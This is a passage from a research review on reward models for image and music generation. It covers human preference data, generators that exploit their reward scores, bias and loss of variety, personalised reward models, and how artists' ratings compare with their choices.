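Fewer judgements of music are publicly available, and they come from several kinds of judge. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) uses five public datasets. Two of them, SongEval and MusicEval, contain expert ratings from 1 to 5, and the other three contain choices between pairs of clips. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger listening studies, with 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people, covering 6,000 songs by 12 generators.

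*TuneJury* (2026) trained an open reward model on four public sources of human judgements. On two tests of listeners' choices, the model came within 1 to 2 percentage points of the two leading models. Listeners' choices seem to depend mainly on the music itself. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) analysed choices on a public website and found that predicted musicality mattered far more than how well a clip matched its prompt. A reward model that learns only from overall choices may therefore do little to make a generator follow instructions.

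*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that developers use the same kind of predictor both to train generators and to evaluate them. If they use the same predictor for both, a higher score may mean only that the generator has learned to produce output that the predictor scores highly.

### What happens when a generator chases the score

The most direct way to test a reward model is to optimise images for it and ask people whether the images got better. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) did this with two general reward models and their own model, PAMELA, which predicts a particular person's taste. They trained PAMELA on about 50,000 ratings that 156 people gave to generated images, along with existing ratings of artworks and photographs.

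In each round of optimisation, a language model wrote 20 versions of a prompt, an image generator drew them, and the reward model picked the best as the starting point for the next round. After up to five rounds, six people compared the results without knowing how each image had been made. Maerten and colleagues turned their 7,650 comparisons into scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. On the usual version of that scale, the scores imply these win rates:

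| Image optimised for | Elo score | Chance of beating the unoptimised image |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste (PAMELA) | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste (PAMELA) | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (the original image) | 1016 | – |
| General taste (HPSv3) | 959 | 42% |
| General quality (Q-Align) | 922 | 37% |

Optimising for either general model made the images worse, even though HPSv3 had predicted individual people's preferences with 64.3% accuracy, the highest of any general model in the study.

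Random errors alone wouldn't explain this. Suppose a score is the sum of how much people like an image and an equally large random error. About half of the lead of the best-scoring image out of 100 would come from luck, and the other half from people liking it more than average. Optimisation does harm only if the score is wrong in a consistent direction that the optimiser can follow.

Several studies have identified such directions. The general models in Maerten and colleagues' study pushed images towards a generic, oversaturated look. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that generators can exploit brightness, contrast and saturation while ignoring the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encouraged unrequested garbled text, and that images drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a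 cartoon.

One quick check is to score the optimised images with a different reward model. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tried this with a method that picks a promising starting point for the generator. ImageReward scored the ordinary image higher than the one from the chosen starting point more than half the time. But reward models can share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a test with people.

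### Loss of variety

Optimising a generator for the highest score may also narrow the range of images it produces. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising for ImageReward or HPS (an earlier relative of HPSv3) made images of people from diverse backgrounds converge on White subjects. Optimising for PickScore produced the largest increase in sexualised images.

Some of this bias comes from the judges. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that individual raters favour attractive faces and that reward models learn this preference from them. ImageReward was less affected than others, plausibly because its instructions to annotators emphasised personal or aesthetic preference the least. A developer can therefore change what a reward model learns by giving the same judges different instructions.

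### When the artist wants something ugly

Artists sometimes want blur, clashing colours or a sense of dread. *Position* tested how reward models treat such requests by rewriting 300 ordinary prompts to ask for effects that annotators usually mark down. Each reward model received the new prompt with two images, one made from the new prompt and one from the ordinary prompt. A vision-language model, whose verdicts agreed well with people's, decided which image actually fitted the new prompt better.

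HPSv3 chose correctly 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and ImageReward did so 76.2% of the time. BLIP, the image-matching model that ImageReward was built from, chose correctly 96.5% of the time with no training on preferences. The reward models therefore probably didn't fail because the prompts were too hard to understand.

The same thing happened with work by people. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur and grain, and generated a clean image of each subject. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank them tenth of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators.

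Generators can pick up this bias from their reward. The researchers asked versions of the image generator Flux for faces with various emotions, and used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed the requested one:

| Version | What its developers rewarded | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | (starting point) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | General taste and matching the prompt | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
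| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

DanceFlux got better at happy faces and worse at every other kind. PrefFlux started from the same model and lost almost none of that model's ability, so the harm came from what DanceFlux's developers rewarded rather than from further training itself.

### Do the remedies work?

PrefFlux is fairly good evidence that rewarding a generator for following the prompt is one remedy. This protects an artist who can put a request into words, but it doesn't help with preferences the artist can't describe.

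Written criteria, as in *RubricRM* and *AutoRubric-T2I*, make it clearer why an image scored well. In principle, they could also reward blur when the prompt asks for it. RubricRM's accuracy on existing pairs is encouraging, but HPSv3 also predicted people's preferences better than its rivals, and optimising a generator for it made images worse.

The developers who found garbled text and unwanted photorealism added a separate penalty for each. They detect garbled text from the image alone, and drift towards photorealism by comparing the image with what the original generator would have made from the same prompt. Penalties like these target known exploits, so a new exploit needs a new penalty.

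PAMELA has the most direct evidence in its favour, because people preferred the images it had guided to the originals. Personalisation accounts for only part of that improvement. Images optimised for another participant beat the originals by 22 Elo points, and optimising for the viewer's own taste added 27 more. The 22-point gain may be due to better training data, since PAMELA learned from images made by recent generators, with 15 people rating each image.

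### How far judges agree

If people disagree about images, a reward model that gives each image a single score can't agree with everyone. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three people judged each of 160 pairs of images, and all three agreed on 73.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

People's own judgements are also inconsistent, especially about images they like almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs that a person had rated nearly the same, PAMELA's accuracy rose from 66% to almost 80%, so noise in the ratings may account for much of what looks like unpredictable taste.

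Evidence on whether artists and other people agree about aesthetics is limited. HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs with over 95% confidence among annotators. Their selection shows that some lay judges agree with artists, but not how closely an ordinary group would. The filtering also removed disagreements that could have shown where artists' taste differs.

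In *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, a small earlier study, Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov watched four people use an evolutionary art program. The computer scientists' images became steadily more complex relative to the formulas behind them, while the graphic designers' images showed no clear trend. With only four users, that could easily be a difference between individuals rather than between professions. Properly measuring how far artists and lay judges agree would require both groups to compare the same works, with nobody screened out for disagreeing.

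### What a personal reward model gains

A general reward model can't predict both choices when two people prefer opposite images, because it gives both the same answer. Maerten and colleagues tested PAMELA on such pairs of images, where guessing would score 50%. It was right 61.4% of the time for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55.2% for new people. Across all pairs, it scored 66.3% for new people when given 15 ratings from each, only 2 points more than HPSv3.

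Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, found larger gains with a simpler model. It scores each image on 50 visual dimensions that are the same for everyone, and a person's reward is the sum of those scores, weighted by that person's own 50 weights. Bai and colleagues fitted the weights to real choices by 631 users of the website that supplied PickScore's data, and tested them on 50 further choices by each user.

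For users with 31 to 60 choices to learn from, personal weights predicted 77.1% of new choices and shared weights predicted 69.3%. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group, including users with only 11 to 20 choices. That is normally far too few to fit 50 weights, but the method starts from the average user's weights and penalises large departures from them, so it relies on average taste when there is little evidence about the individual.

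These gains aren't directly comparable with PAMELA's. Bai and colleagues also adjusted the shared dimensions to fit the same 631 users, whereas PAMELA's new users weren't included in its training. PAMELA's raters scored images one at a time, which produces many near-ties.

Bai and colleagues then used the personal rewards to guide an image generator. GPT-5.5 was shown ten of the user's past choices and chose the personalised image over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. The users themselves didn't judge the images. On four general measures of quality, the personalised images did about as well as the ordinary ones.

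*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes another way to learn from a few of a user's choices. A model writes an explanation of why the user preferred each image, then uses the explanations to infer the user's criteria. This could suit artists because they could correct wrong explanations.

### How few judgements are enough?

When ordinary users choose between generated images, 11 to 20 choices are enough to predict a user's preferences better than average taste does. Predicting one artist's judgements closely may take many more. McCormack and Lomas used 1,421 labelled images but didn't report how accuracy changed with fewer, so the minimum could be well below that.

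How well a model can learn an artist's judgement also depends on whether its features include what the artist cares about. Bai and colleagues built their 50 dimensions from about 500 visual attributes, such as palette, composition and mood. If an artist cares about something outside that list, better weights won't help. Lomas's results are reassuring, because features from ordinary photographs worked well for his abstract forms.

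A fitted reward can predict choices well even when its weights are wrong. Bai and colleagues also tested their fitting method on simulated users, who judged images by a weighted sum of five automatic scores and never made mistakes. After 100 choices, the fitted reward for one of these users predicted about 89% of new choices. But its average weight on one score was 0.44 instead of 0.22, and its weight on another was 0 instead of 0.11. Some of the scores tend to rise and fall together, so the choices contained little information about which of them mattered. A generator that optimised the fitted reward could produce images in which those scores no longer rise and fall together, and the wrong weights would then make the reward less accurate about what the user prefers.

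### Artists' feedback and artists' behaviour

None of these experiments compared what an artist says about works with what the same artist does on the same task. The study of brush strokes recorded what painters did, but not how they judged the strokes. McCormack and Lomas modelled an artist's scores and categories, but didn't try to infer his taste from how he explored the system. We therefore can't say from this evidence whether an artist's judgements or actions give a better model of their taste.

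Evolutionary art would suit this comparison because the program can record everything the artist does. Researchers could ask an artist to rate a sample of forms, and separately record which forms the artist breeds from, discards and finally exhibits. They could then fit one reward function to the ratings and another to the behaviour, and test which better predicts the artist's judgement of new work.

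An artist's ratings and choices of parents might well differ, even if the artist is perfectly consistent. A rating reflects how good the artist thinks a form is now, but the choice of a parent also depends on what its descendants might be like. McCormack and Lomas observe that the richest forms often appear where one type of growth is about to change into another, so an artist might breed from a dull form because it is close to such a point. In RL terms, the rating reflects the form's reward, and the choice of parent reflects its value. A learner that treats every chosen parent as a favourite, as Ekárt and colleagues' program did, will confuse reward with value. IRL is designed to separate them, but it would need a model of how parents produce offspring and of how well the artist can predict the result.
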